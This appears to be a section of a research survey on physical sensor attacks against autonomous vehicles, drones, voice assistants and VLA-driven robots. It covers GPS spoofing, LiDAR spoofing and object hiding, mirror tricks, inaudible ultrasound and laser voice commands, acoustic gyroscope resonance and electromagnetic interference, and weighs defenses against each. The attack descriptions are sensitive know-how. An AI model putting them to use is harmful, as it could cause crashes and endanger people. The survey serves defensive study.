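With more than four satellites, a receiver has more equations than unknowns and can test whether the equations agree. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), developed to protect aircraft from faulty satellites, does this with a residual test like those in the previous section. It compares each measured pseudorange with the one expected at the computed position.

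The counting rules for sensors apply here with a small change. Four true pseudoranges determine the position, so a wrong position can fit all the pseudoranges perfectly only if at most three of them are true. With *n* satellites in a good arrangement, at least *n − 3* pseudoranges must therefore be false, and *n − 3* is the security index from the previous section. The table shows how many false pseudoranges a receiver can always handle when measurement noise is small.

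| Satellites in use | False pseudoranges it can detect | False pseudoranges it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 |

RAIM protects very well against a satellite with a broken clock, but much less well against spoofing, because one transmitter can imitate every satellite at once, and RAIM raises no alarm if all the false pseudoranges agree. The test is still useful when the imitation is incomplete. For example, if someone falsifies only the GPS signals, a receiver that also uses Galileo may detect a mismatch between the two systems.

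Receivers can also check the signals themselves for signs of interference. A receiver automatically adjusts its amplifier to the total radio energy coming in and separately measures how clearly each satellite's signal stands out from the noise. According to Zeng and colleagues, an amplifier change with no matching change in clarity suggests spoofing, whereas a drop in both suggests jamming. A supervisor could use this check to learn which of the two problems to expect, and it needs no new hardware. But signal strength also varies naturally, so the check may miss a counterfeit that is only slightly stronger than the real signals.

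Other checks look for distortion where genuine and counterfeit signals overlap. Reflections from buildings cause similar distortion, so these checks tend to produce false alarms. Zeng and colleagues cite one method that reached 87 percent accuracy on recorded attacks, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Another reached more than 95 percent in drone experiments, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. If a drone ran the latter method every second and the 5 percent rate applied to each check, its supervisor would get about 180 false alarms an hour.

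A vehicle that correctly detects a false signal still lacks a reliable position. Inertial sensors and cameras can guide a drone for a while, but Zeng and colleagues consider satellite navigation the only practical source of precise absolute positions over long periods. For this reason, Shepard and colleagues recommended that drones combine spoofing detection with a flight mode that does not need GPS.

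## Laboratory and road experiments on LiDAR

Most driverless taxis rely heavily on LiDAR to locate the cars and people around them, because satellite signals give a vehicle only its own position. Researchers have used laser light or mirrors to add false objects to LiDAR data, remove real ones, and shift a vehicle's estimate of its own position.

### How LiDAR measures distance

A LiDAR sends out a short pulse of laser light and measures the delay before the echo returns. The light travels to the object and back, so the distance is

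*d = ct/2*,

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the delay. Light travels about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond, which is a billionth of a second. If an echo returns after 200 nanoseconds, the light has traveled 60 meters, so the object is 30 meters away. A timing error of one nanosecond changes the result by 15 centimeters.

The sensor repeats this measurement in thousands of directions and typically completes 10 to 20 scans a second. Each echo gives one point in space, and together the points form a three-dimensional outline of the scene, called a point cloud. Detection software searches the point cloud for shapes such as cars and pedestrians. Localization software compares it with a map or with earlier scans to work out where the vehicle is.

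LiDARs use near-infrared light, whose wavelength is slightly too long for the human eye to detect. People beside the road therefore cannot see the sensor's pulses or laser light that interferes with them.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* that an ordinary LiDAR cannot distinguish its own echo from other laser light that arrives while it is waiting for that echo. If an object is 30 meters away but a stronger false pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, the sensor may report a point at 15 meters. The sensor takes each point's direction from where it aimed its own pulse, so false light can move a point nearer or farther but not sideways.

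Enough false points in the shape of a car can make the detection software report a car that is not there. If false points replace the real ones on a pedestrian, the software may miss the pedestrian. If false points change enough of the scan, the localization software may match it to the wrong place.

### False objects and missing objects

Most early experiments added false points to the LiDAR data, though laboratory work in 2017 hid a small metal plate for less than four seconds. In 2022, researchers in Florida, Michigan and Japan hid stationary obstacles and walking pedestrians, as described in the University of Florida's *Laser attack blinds autonomous vehicles, deleting pedestrians and confusing cars*. The genuine echoes still reached the sensor, but it kept the false ones instead. The laser was only about 15 feet away, and the vehicles moved slowly. The team studied the effect on driving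 in simulation, where a car kept accelerating toward a pedestrian missing from its data.

These attacks depended on knowing when the sensor would send its next pulse. Many newer LiDARs have one of two features that make this much harder, although manufacturers added them to keep neighboring LiDARs from interfering with one another:

- Timing randomization varies the moment at which the sensor sends each pulse. If that moment shifts unpredictably by up to 100 nanoseconds, a false point can land up to 15 meters from where the attacker wanted it.
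- Pulse fingerprinting sends pulses in pairs and varies the gap between them. The sensor accepts an echo only if it has the expected gap.

In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, Irvine, and Keio University in Japan studied nine commercial LiDARs to find out how much these features help. They could draw a false object of a chosen shape on only one, an older model. On that sensor they could place more than 6,000 false points, enough to imitate a nearby car directly. Earlier researchers had managed about 200 and also had to exploit weaknesses in the detection software.

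To estimate the effect of the newer features, the team added the measured timing variation to a simulated false car and tested several detectors on the result. Five detectors trained on the same data reported the false car in 80 to 100 percent of cases without randomization, but their average rates fell to between 16 and 34 percent with it.

The training data made an even larger difference. When the team trained one detector design on five different datasets, the average rate at which it reported the false car under randomization ranged from 10 to 100 percent. The version that always reported the false car could recognize a vehicle from as few as ten points. This sensitivity helps a detector find a real car that is mostly out of view. The detectors most easily misled by false cars were also generally the hardest to stop from detecting real ones, so adjusting a detector to prevent one error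 may make the other more likely.

Hiding an object requires less precision than faking one, because the false points can land anywhere as long as they replace the real ones. Outdoors, the team made five parked cars disappear from a detector's output for more than ten seconds.

In a simulation, a car drove at 40 km/h toward a stationary one. With a sensor that used timing randomization, the moving car crashed in all ten trials when the attack began hiding the stationary car from at least 17 meters away, and in none when it began at 10 meters. With a fingerprinted sensor, it never crashed. The detector still missed the stationary car in up to 32 percent of cases, but the software that tracks objects from scan to scan probably compensated for the misses.

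Fingerprinting was much less effective against false objects. About a hundred false points could still pass the check by chance, and in the team's modeling, a hundred points scattered over the outline of a car were usually enough for a detector to report a car. Timing randomization worked better against false objects and fingerprinting worked better against attacks that hide real objects, but neither solved both problems.

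### A road test at 60 km/h

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, was the first to show such effects on a car at normal road speeds. The experiments took place on a closed private road, and the laser reached the car from up to 110 meters away. The table separates four tests that are easy to confuse.

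| Test | LiDAR | Driver | Top speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a pedestrian | Newer, with timing randomization | Human | 60 km/h | Hidden at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away |
| Hide a pedestrian | Newer, with fingerprinting | Human | 60 km/h | Hidden 100% of the time beyond 40 m, but 50% at 20 to 30 m |
| Hide an inflatable car | Older | Software | 5 km/h | The car drove into it |
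| Create a false wall | Older | Software | 15 km/h | The car stopped |

The 96 percent figure comes from the first test, at the highest speed. Without the laser, the detector found the pedestrian in every scan between 20 and 40 meters, so the laser caused the misses there. The pedestrian stood beside the lane, and a person drove the car, so the figure measures the detector's misses, not how often a driverless car would have hit someone.

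The fingerprinted sensor's results are harder to interpret. At 20 to 30 meters, its detector found the pedestrian only 49 percent of the time even without the laser, so the attack's 50 percent success rate is no evidence of an effect at that distance. The evidence is stronger at 40 to 50 meters, where the detector found the pedestrian 70 percent of the time without the laser but never under attack at 60 km/h. Fingerprinting alone no longer reliably prevented hiding, which reversed part of the earlier finding.

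Only the last two tests had driving software in control. In a normal run, the car stopped 7 meters before the inflatable car. With the laser on, the car did not detect the inflatable one and drove into it. The low speed prevented damage, but it also means nobody has shown the full sequence, from laser to crash, at 60 km/h.

A supervisor would notice the false wall more easily than the missing car, because anyone on the scene can see when a car stops with nothing in its way. A car that has failed to detect a pedestrian keeps driving as it would on a clear road. At 60 km/h, it covers nearly 17 meters a second and needs about 20 meters to brake, so a safety driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react must start reacting at least 45 meters before the pedestrian. A car that brakes gently, at 3 meters per second squared, would only be starting to slow at about that distance, so the safety driver cannot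 wait to see whether it does.

The LiDAR reading can give an earlier clue. The lasers that hid objects worked much like jamming and left points scattered at random where the pedestrian should have been. Sato and colleagues think software could easily recognize this pattern, and they recommend that the car slow down when this happens. The software could also warn a supervisor that part of the LiDAR's view is unreliable, although the warning would not show what is there.

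### Stronger fingerprints

A more complicated fingerprint is harder to match, but it shortens the sensor's range. Laser light can harm eyes even when people cannot see it, so safety rules limit the total power. If a sensor uses *N* pulses for each measurement instead of one, each pulse can have only 1/*N* of the power. The range then falls to roughly 1/√*N* of what it was, so using four pulses would cut it by about half.

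Nonaka and colleagues also vary the strength of the two pulses, which avoids adding more. Suppose the sensor sends a pair with strengths in the ratio 5:3. Both pulses travel the same path and lose the same fraction of their power, so a genuine echo should keep that ratio. A false pair must match both the gap and the ratio.

In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 meters away, the sensor kept 73 percent of its points during the attack with this check and none without it, and the pedestrian reappeared in the point cloud. The team built a prototype chip, but they scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, rather than having the chip perform it live. They tested only one kind of attack.

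Other defenses use the sensor's raw signal, before the sensor reduces it to a list of points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) proposes using a neural network to rebuild the scene from this signal during a jamming attack, which many researchers had considered virtually impossible. In *From Lab to Road*, Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2025) use the raw signal to detect attacks. Most commercial LiDARs do not give users access to the raw signal, so a company that buys its sensors may be unable to add such a defense itself.

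### Errors in the vehicle's own position

LiDAR can locate a vehicle to within centimeters, much more precisely than ordinary satellite positioning. Software shifts and rotates each new scan until it lines up with a map or the previous scan, and the shift that fits best gives the vehicle's movement. False or missing points can make the wrong shift fit best.

In real-world tests with ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide et al., 2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 meters, wider than a typical lane, in three common localization algorithms. A car touches the lane line if it drifts by 0.29 meters on a local road or 0.74 meters on a highway. The result applies to vehicles that find their position with LiDAR alone and follow a fixed route, such as an autonomous shuttle bus. Many driverless cars also use satellite receivers and inertial sensors, which could limit the error.

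As with satellite spoofing, a remote map can show the vehicle in its lane while it drifts out, but a passenger or a remote supervisor with live video would see the vehicle nearing the lane line.

The 2025 attack worked mainly where the surroundings had few distinct features. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) extended the result to city streets and indoor spaces, where researchers had expected localization to be robust. Nagata and colleagues expect the attack to have limited effect on newer LiDARs, which fits the earlier finding that timing randomization makes false points hard to place.

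The same paper offers a defense that needs no new hardware. Laser light does not affect a vehicle's inertial sensors or the sensors that count its wheel turns, so software can compare their measurements of movement with LiDAR's. If the direction or speed differs too much, the vehicle stops using the LiDAR position and navigates by the other sensors until the attack ends. This method detected the false positions with more than 90 percent accuracy. The vehicle can navigate without LiDAR only for a short time, though, because inertial errors accumulate.

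### Mirrors and shadows

A mirror can mislead LiDAR without any added light. If a pulse bounces off a mirror, hits an object and returns by the same route, the sensor calculates the object's position as if the pulse had traveled in a straight line. If the mirror is 10 meters away and the object is 8 meters from the mirror, the sensor reports something 18 meters away, directly behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. A mirror can also hide an object by deflecting the pulses that would have reached it.

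Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested both effects outdoors. A real vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, braked for an obstacle that did not exist. The vehicle tests took place at low speed in clear weather, so they do not show what would happen in fast traffic or rain.

Timing randomization and fingerprinting cannot help against a mirror, because the returning pulse is the sensor's own. Supervisors can see a mirror, unlike a laser, but they cannot see the infrared reflection, so even if they notice a mirror by the road, they may have no reason to connect it with the car's braking.

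*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) presents software that uses the physics of reflection to identify the false points that mirrors create. Every such point appears behind the mirror, along a line through its surface, and because the mirror is opaque, the sensor cannot have measured the point directly. The light also reflects off the mirror twice and loses power each time. For example, a mirror that reflects 90 percent of the light leaves 81 percent after both reflections.

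On nine recordings of the earlier mirror attack, the software removed 96.31 percent of the false object's points and left 99.99 percent of all other points untouched. In simulated drives without this defense, the car stopped for the false object, and when another car was following, that car rear-ended it. With the defense, neither happened. The defense does not cover hidden objects, and the team did not study the effects of weather.

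Detectors can also react to missing points. A solid object blocks the laser and leaves an empty "shadow" behind it, and detectors trained on such scenes learn to associate the shadow with the object. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible but Detected*, created false shadows with materials that LiDAR measures poorly. In physical tests at 10 meters, the shadows misled one detector in up to 100 percent of cases and another in 98 percent. The team's method for detecting the attack, BB-Validator, succeeded in 100 percent of cases and kept ordinary object detection accurate. None of these figures measures how a whole vehicle would respond.

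### From a sensor error to a dangerous movement

Qi Alfred Chen, senior co-author of the study of nine LiDARs, said that the attacks could "directly trigger various unsafe AV driving behaviors," including emergency braking and collisions (UCI News, *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*, 2024). Zhang, Luo and colleagues are more cautious in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*. They reviewed 121 papers on attacks and defenses, including attacks that use electromagnetic interference on LiDAR, and traced how each error would pass through a vehicle's software. An error at the sensor causes harm only if it persists through sensor fusion, tracking and planning.

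Zhang and colleagues give the example of a false vehicle that appears ahead of a driverless car and makes it brake. To cause sudden braking, the false vehicle has to seem very close, but a real vehicle at close range returns a dense pattern of points that is hard to imitate. They consider a false vehicle within 5 meters difficult to produce against modern sensors and robust detectors.

Even a convincing false vehicle in the LiDAR data may not change how the car drives. The car's camera shows an empty road, so the false vehicle matters only if sensor fusion gives the LiDAR more weight. It must also persist from one scan to the next, because tracking software may discard an object that appears only briefly. The planner needs to brake only if the false vehicle is in the car's path or seems about to enter it. A distant one may have no effect unless the prediction software predicts a conflict.

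To hide a real object, an attack must also keep working over many scans, because tracking software can tolerate a few missed detections. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 96 percent of scans, and each scan is independent, the chance that it misses the pedestrian ten times in a row is about 66 percent (0.96 to the tenth power). If it misses the pedestrian in half of the scans, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. Real scans are not independent, however, and a single detection may not be enough to prevent a crash. In one simulated crash in the study of nine LiDARs, the detector briefly found the car ahead but then lost it, and the vehicle hit it.

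An attack's effect can also depend on the driving software. Some researchers tried to make a parked car seem about to move, so that a driverless car would brake for it. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo, Baidu's driving system, does not predict the movement of nearly stationary objects, so the same error might have no effect there. An experiment that connects a detector directly to a simple planner can leave out such safeguards.

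The largest gap in the evidence concerns fusion. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the survey, researchers had tested only 4 on systems that combined several sensors. Fusion could stop many of the other 55, but the survey does not establish how many. Sato and colleagues, who ran the road test, argued that fusion is far from a sufficient defense because current driverless cars depend so heavily on LiDAR. However, their test car detected obstacles with a single LiDAR, so the test does not show whether fusion would be sufficient. They did not test commercial robotaxis, which may have additional defenses. They warned companies about the results before publication.

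The survey's conclusions about each attack are expert judgments rather than new measurements. Two specialists traced each attack separately and resolved their differences, and 15 other researchers reviewed a sample. The survey also assumes that a vehicle has separate stages for perception, prediction and planning. It excludes systems in which a single AI model does most of this work, so its account of where errors stop may not apply to robots that use a VLA model.

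## Laboratory experiments with sound, light and electromagnetic interference

The satellite and LiDAR experiments mostly imitated genuine signals, but other laboratory experiments have used out-of-band signals. Most of these signals' effects have one of three physical causes: microphones distort ultrasound, inertial sensors resonate with sound, and wires pick up radio waves.

### Ultrasound and microphones

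Microphones and their amplifiers produce a voltage nearly proportional to the air pressure on the microphone's membrane. They slightly distort strong sounds, however, and the distortion adds tones that were not in the original. When a microphone distorts ultrasound, some of the added tones can fall within the range of the human voice. If those tones have the pattern of speech, the device records a spoken command.

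Devices usually filter ultrasound out of the recording. But the false command is already in the frequency range of real speech when it reaches the filter, so the filter lets it through.

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested this effect on 16 models of phone, watch, computer, smart speaker and car, which used seven speech recognition systems between them. Nearly all the devices accepted inaudible commands. For example, the commands started a video call on a phone and changed the navigation in an Audi. The maximum working distance ranged from 2 centimeters for one phone to 175 for another. Results were similar for two phones of the same model but differed between models running the same voice assistant, so the outcome depended mainly on the microphone hardware.

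Background noise made longer commands much less reliable. A smartwatch carried out an inaudible command to switch on airplane mode every time in office noise, 80 percent of the time in café noise and 30 percent of the time in street noise. The short phrase that wakes the voice assistant still worked 90 percent of the time in street noise.

Song and Mittal independently found the same effect in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017). Their commands succeeded every time on an Android phone 3 meters away and 80 percent of the time on an Amazon Echo speaker 2 meters away. Later researchers reached about 20 meters, the longest range in the review by Xiao and colleagues. The review also describes a natural limit on these attacks. Loudspeakers and air distort sound too, so very strong ultrasound can make part of the hidden command audible.

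A person nearby cannot hear an ultrasonic command but may notice that a device has picked it up, because many devices light up, reply aloud or display the words they have recognized. With a voice-controlled robot, a supervisor across the room might notice only that the robot had started an unexpected task, which would look the same if it had misheard a real person.

The recording itself can also reveal the attack. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on ten recordings, and it correctly sorted 14 others into genuine and inaudible commands. The test shows that distortion leaves a trace, but all 24 recordings contained the same two-word phrase in synthetic voices, so a classifier might not find that trace in everyday speech.

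### Laser light and microphones

Laser light can make a microphone record false sounds because the membrane absorbs some of the light and warms slightly, and the heat makes it move.

In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) used this effect to send voice commands to 17 devices, mainly smart speakers, phones and tablets. All 17 responded from at least several meters away, and some smart speakers responded from 110 meters, the length of the longest corridor available. In another test, they sent commands from a tower to a smart speaker 75 meters away, through a closed double-pane window.

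Recognition could drop sharply over a few meters. One small speaker recognized 39 of 40 commands at 20 meters, 27 at 25 meters and none at 27 meters.

Light can travel much farther than ultrasound, but it needs a clear line of sight and usually careful aim at the microphone's small opening. A thick fabric cover may block it. Sugawara and colleagues expected phones and watches to be hard to target because people move them around, and a moving robot should be hard to target for the same reason.

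The owner of a device might notice the laser's spot on it, its indicator lights or its spoken reply. An infrared laser leaves no visible spot, but the team tried one only from about 30 centimeters. The indicator lights and the reply are responses to the reading, so they do not depend on the laser's color.

Every device in the study had several microphones, and the laser usually lit only one. Speech would have reached them all, but the devices still carried out the commands because their software did not require matching signals from the microphones. Comparing the signals could detect a laser that lights only one microphone, but it might miss light that covers them all.

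### Sound and gyroscopes

The gyroscope chip in a drone contains a tiny mass that vibrates in one direction. When the chip rotates, the mass also moves sideways, and the chip calculates how fast it is turning from this sideways movement. Sound that matches the mass's natural rate of vibration can also move it sideways, because each push adds to the last, as when someone pushes a swing in time with its motion.

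This vibration is much faster than any movement of the drone, but it can look slow in the data the flight software receives, because the chip measures motion only at intervals. Engineers call this aliasing. If someone photographs a clock every 61 seconds, the second hand makes a full turn and moves one second further between photographs, so in the pictures it seems to advance by only one second each time.

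Researchers already knew that loud noise made these chips less accurate. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues asked whether someone could use this effect to bring down a drone. They played single tones to 15 types of gyroscope from four manufacturers. Seven types resonated, and their readings varied dozens of times more than normal. The datasheets for six of the 15 types gave no information about resonance, and three of those six resonated.

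The team then tested two drones with susceptible gyroscopes. One lost control and crashed in all 20 trials, shortly after the sound began. The other did not crash, so a susceptible sensor does not always make the whole drone susceptible.

A fluctuating reading can be so disruptive partly because of how flight controllers work. A typical controller responds to the size of the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Responding to the rate of change helps the drone settle without overshooting, but it also produces abrupt commands to the rotors when the reading jumps around.

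The speakers were attached to the drones, according to Discover's *sound can knock drones out of the air*, so the crashes do not show that sound from the ground would work. The researchers said a much louder source might work from about 40 meters. In later experiments by other teams, the longest range of any sound attack on an inertial sensor was 7.7 meters, according to Xiao and colleagues.

Some of the gyroscopes resonated with audible sound and others with ultrasound, so a bystander might hear a tone or nothing. The false readings would stand out in a detailed log, but a pilot's screen normally shows the drone's estimated position and attitude, not raw gyroscope data. The pilot would probably not notice a problem until the drone behaved abnormally, when there was little time left to prevent a crash.

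### Sound and camera stabilization

Many cameras keep the picture sharp with a stabilizer, which compensates for movement reported by an inertial sensor. In *Poltergeist* (2021), Ji, Cheng and colleagues used sound to make the sensor report motion while the camera was still. The stabilizer compensated for this false motion and blurred the picture, which could make object detection software misclassify objects in it.

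This experiment shows that a camera may be less independent of other sensors than it seems. A designer might plan to use video to check the inertial sensor, but if the camera's stabilizer relies on that sensor, one sound can affect both. Under the counting rules described earlier, the two would then not count as separate sources.

A remote supervisor could see the blur, but ordinary vibration or fast movement would look much the same. Someone beside the vehicle could see that it was standing still, so ordinary motion was unlikely to be the cause, but they might not hear the sound that caused the blur.

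### Wires that act as antennas

Radio interference changes a sensor's reading most when the affected wire is the right length for the signal's wavelength, so devices with different wiring layouts react to different frequencies.

Digital wiring usually tolerates small disturbances because the receiver only has to distinguish ones from zeros, but stronger interference can still corrupt the data. In *GlitchHiker* (2023), Jiang, Ji and colleagues used electromagnetic interference to alter camera images as they traveled from the image sensor to the computer. Xiao and colleagues explain that the communication cable acted as an antenna. They also reviewed two experiments that interfered with the image sensor's circuits, and neither worked from more than a meter away.

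People cannot sense the interference, and if the video goes only to an AI model, nobody will see the stripes it may leave in the picture. The image sensor can send a short code computed from each image, and software can detect damage on a digital link by checking whether the code still matches the image. This check cannot detect interference that altered the measurement before the sensor digitized it.

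### Interference with five LiDARs

Earlier work had shown that electromagnetic interference could disturb a LiDAR's distance measurements. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested such interference on five commercial LiDARs and produced four effects, which differ in how easily a supervisor could notice them.

| Effect | LiDARs affected | Possible clue for a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
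| Distance errors of up to about 10 cm | 4 of 5 | Surfaces look slightly rough or wavy |
| Missing points | 5 of 5 | Gaps in the point cloud |
| Shutdown | 2 of 5 | No data until someone restarts the sensor |
| False points | 2 of 2 tested | Objects that the camera does not show |

The distance errors did little harm to object detection. The team added simulated errors of up to 10 centimeters to a public driving dataset and ran five detectors on it. All five kept more than 92 percent of their normal accuracy. The three detectors that combined LiDAR with a camera were generally the least affected, although the one that ran detection on each sensor's data separately before merging the results was less robust than the other two.

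Missing points are more serious, because a detector cannot use LiDAR to find an object that has no points. Two of the five sensors could lose their entire point cloud, and the other three lost part of it. Four used timing randomization and three used coded pulses. These features help a LiDAR reject false light, but they did not prevent interference from reaching its electronics.

The team could hide a parked car from one LiDAR at distances of up to 5.5 meters. When the LiDAR was on a car moving at less than 10 km/h, the detector missed a nearby car in 87 percent of scans on a straight road and 84 percent on a turn. The interference came from within about 4 meters. Lasers work from much farther away, as in the 110-meter road test, but need more precise aim.

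As a safety feature, a LiDAR monitors its own temperature, power supply and motor, partly because a stalled motor could keep the laser pointed at one spot and injure someone's eyes. Interference can make one of these monitors report a serious fault, and the LiDAR then switches itself off. The team caused a shutdown only from 50 centimeters or less, but the sensor stayed off after the interference ended. A supervisor would quickly learn that the sensor had failed but might blame a broken motor, since that is the kind of fault the LiDAR had reported.

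Only two older models shut down. Jin and colleagues suggest that manufacturers have improved how newer ones handle serious faults. They did not test commercial driverless cars, which have other sensors and safety measures, so the experiments do not show how such a car would respond to any of the four effects.

### From the laboratory to real settings

Xiao and colleagues rated published attacks by how much the attacker had to know about the sensor, how far away the attack worked, and how expensive and bulky the equipment was. No type of signal did well on all four:

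- Ultrasound works on many microphones without detailed knowledge of the model, because all microphones distort sound to some degree. The equipment is often cheap, but most demonstrations covered only short distances.
- Sound affects an inertial sensor only near that sensor's natural rate of vibration, so the attacker has to know the rate. The amplifiers also tend to be difficult to carry.
- Lasers have the longest range, but at long distances they usually need a fixed mount to stay on target.
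- Radio interference generally requires knowledge of the particular device and expensive, bulky equipment. Many demonstrations worked only within 10 centimeters, so the 5.5 meters in the LiDAR study was unusually far.

These limits make most of the laboratory attacks harder to carry out against a moving robot than against a device on a table. Distance and alignment keep changing, and the robot's motors may add noise or its casing may block part of the signal. Xiao and colleagues also warn that researchers tend to choose conditions that favor success, which can exaggerate the practical threat.

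Some of the limits may not last. The ratings describe the equipment researchers used, which was often more capable than the attack required. Jin and colleagues reproduced all four LiDAR effects on one sensor with much cheaper equipment. The cost of an attack is therefore less reassuring than its limited range, which depends on how quickly the signal weakens as it travels.

There is also little evidence that a false reading leads to a dangerous movement. Of the experiments described here, only the drone test showed a robot losing control. The others ended with an accepted command, a damaged picture or a missed object. Much of the evidence comes from one group. Xiaoyu Ji and Wenyuan Xu of Zhejiang University co-wrote the 2017 ultrasound study, the camera stabilization study, both electromagnetic studies and the review of how practical such attacks are. Other teams independently produced the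 laser and gyroscope results and confirmed the ultrasound effect.

### Hardware defenses and their costs

Engineers can block an unwanted signal, make the sensor less responsive to it, or make the interference detectable. Xiao and colleagues rated the burden of each defense based on their reading of earlier research.

| Defense | Skill needed | Cost | Effect on normal use | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
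| Less sensitive transducer | Moderate | Low | Low | Medium |
| Better filtering | Expert | Medium | Medium | High |
| Shielding | Moderate | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Randomized output or sampling | Moderate | Low | Medium | Low |
| Anomaly detection, including dummy circuits | Expert | Medium | Medium | High |

One defense is to use less sensitive transducers, since a microphone that barely responds to ultrasound has little signal to distort. The iPhone 6 Plus, one of the phones in the 2017 study, already resisted well. It never correctly recognized an inaudible command, and the inaudible wake phrase worked only from 2 centimeters away. This defense must be built into the original design, so it does not help devices already in use. Designers also often want a sensor to respond to weak signals, and greater sensitivity can make it easier to disturb.

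A filter removes signals outside the range that a sensor needs, but it has to act before those signals turn into something that looks genuine. A filter after a microphone's amplifier cannot remove a false voice that the amplifier has created. A gyroscope needs its filter before the sampling stage, because a fast vibration may look like a slow turn once it has been sampled. Real filters also let through a small part of the unwanted signal, which can be enough for an attack if the signal is strong.

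A shield works best when the wanted and unwanted signals travel differently. Sound can bend around a small opaque plate in front of a microphone's membrane, but a laser beam cannot. Sugawara and colleagues found several existing microphone designs with such barriers, meant mainly to protect the membrane from sudden pressure changes. Foam around a gyroscope is a simple, inexpensive way to reduce sound, according to earlier work that Son and colleagues cite. Metal can block radio waves, but a metal casing cannot completely enclose a LiDAR, which needs an opening for its laser.

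Where a shield is impractical, a circuit can carry the measurement as the difference between the voltages on two wires. Interference that adds the same voltage to both wires leaves the difference unchanged. But the wires never match perfectly, so some interference remains. Jin and colleagues note that shielding, filters and two-wire circuits all make a LiDAR more complex and expensive. They also suggest updating the standards for electromagnetic testing, because interference affected all five LiDARs even though manufacturers already test them rigorously before sale.

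**Randomized sampling**, which takes measurements at irregular intervals, makes aliasing much harder to exploit. If the photographer takes pictures of the clock at unpredictable times, the second hand appears at scattered positions instead of advancing steadily. In the same way, a false slow rotation in a gyroscope's readings becomes random noise. This prevents a convincing false reading, but it does not recover the true one. A controller can ignore some noise, but noisy gyroscope readings can still be dangerous, as the drone crashes show.

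A dummy circuit picks up the same interference as the real sensor but does not respond to what the sensor measures. For example, a dummy temperature circuit could have the same wiring as the real one but no part that responds to heat. Its output should stay constant when the temperature changes, so a sudden change in output suggests interference. For gyroscopes, researchers have proposed a similar structure that would respond to disruptive sound but not to rotation. The gyroscope could then subtract this response from its reading.

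The dummy sensor has to match the real one closely. Otherwise, it may miss interference that affects the real sensor or react to interference that does not. When it works, it gives a supervisor evidence of a signal that people cannot sense, even if the real sensor's reading looks normal. It does not show whether the signal came from an attacker or a nearby radio transmitter, but a supervisor may not need to know the source to decide that the robot should slow down.

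## Experiments on robots and software agents run by AI models

Most of the laboratory experiments ended with a corrupted image or an accepted command. A robot's next action depends on the software that turns sensor readings into movement, and in many newer robots a single AI model makes up most of that software.

### How a VLA model turns images and speech into movement

A VLA model works in a repeating cycle. Cameras photograph the scene, and speech recognition software converts a spoken instruction into text. Encoders turn the images and text into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, in which similar content gets similar numbers. A language model processes these embeddings and produces action tokens, which are coded descriptions of a movement. An action decoder converts the tokens into commands for the robot, such as moving the gripper two centimeters to the left and closing it. The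 robot moves, and the cameras take new images.

Models differ mainly in the last step. OpenVLA, an openly available model, generates a movement one token at a time, much as a chatbot generates words. Another model, pi0, starts with random movements and refines them into a smooth motion.

This design leaves fewer places to check a sensor reading. In a driverless car with separate modules, the perception software might detect a pedestrian 20 meters ahead, and other software can check that detection against the LiDAR data. A VLA model outputs only the robot's movement. Its embeddings contain information about a cup on the table, but nobody can read the cup's position from them as they could from a list of detected objects. According to Ma and colleagues, earlier robots used machine learning only in particular parts and kept a mostly modular structure that engineers could interpret, while newer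 ones learn to map sensor readings directly to actions.

A supervisor can still check the robot's inputs and outputs. The camera images may show stripes or blur, the transcript may contain words that nobody said, and the robot may move strangely. But a transcript may not always be available, because a model that uses features of the sound itself to generate movements does not need to write down what it heard. *Listen Before Act* (2026) presents a VLA model of this kind. Using sound this way helps when the camera alone cannot show what the robot should do.

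### Eight kinds of interference in simulation

*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of physical sensor attacks on VLA models. The team included Ji and Xu, who had worked on several of the laboratory experiments in the previous section. They tested OpenVLA, pi0 and a variant of each: OpenVLA-OFT, which adds more camera views and the arm's own joint positions, and pi0-fast, which encodes movements differently from pi0.

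Six of the eight kinds of interference affected the cameras:

- a laser that blinded the camera
- a false image from a projector
- colored stripes from a laser
- colored stripes from electromagnetic interference
- truncation, in which electromagnetic interference made the camera join parts of different images
- blur from ultrasound that disturbed the image stabilizer

The other two affected the microphone. One drowned out the spoken instruction, and the other added a false instruction after the real one. People nearby could notice some of these signals, such as a projected image.

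The team first reproduced the effects in software. They recorded how real cameras and microphones responded to some of the signals and modeled the rest from published descriptions. They then applied the effects to a simulated robot arm, using three strengths of each kind of camera interference. The arm attempted four sets of tasks: the same objects in different arrangements (Spatial), different objects (Object), different goals in an unchanging scene (Goal), and longer tasks with several steps (Long).

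The strongest laser blinding cut OpenVLA's success rate on the Spatial tasks from 84.7 percent to 0, and the rate was also 0 on the other three task sets. On the Spatial tasks, medium blinding cut the rate to 68.2 percent, and the weakest blinding had no clear effect. Blur was more damaging, and even the weakest blur cut OpenVLA's success rate on the Spatial tasks to 3.4 percent, while OpenVLA-OFT's rate was still 98.2 percent.

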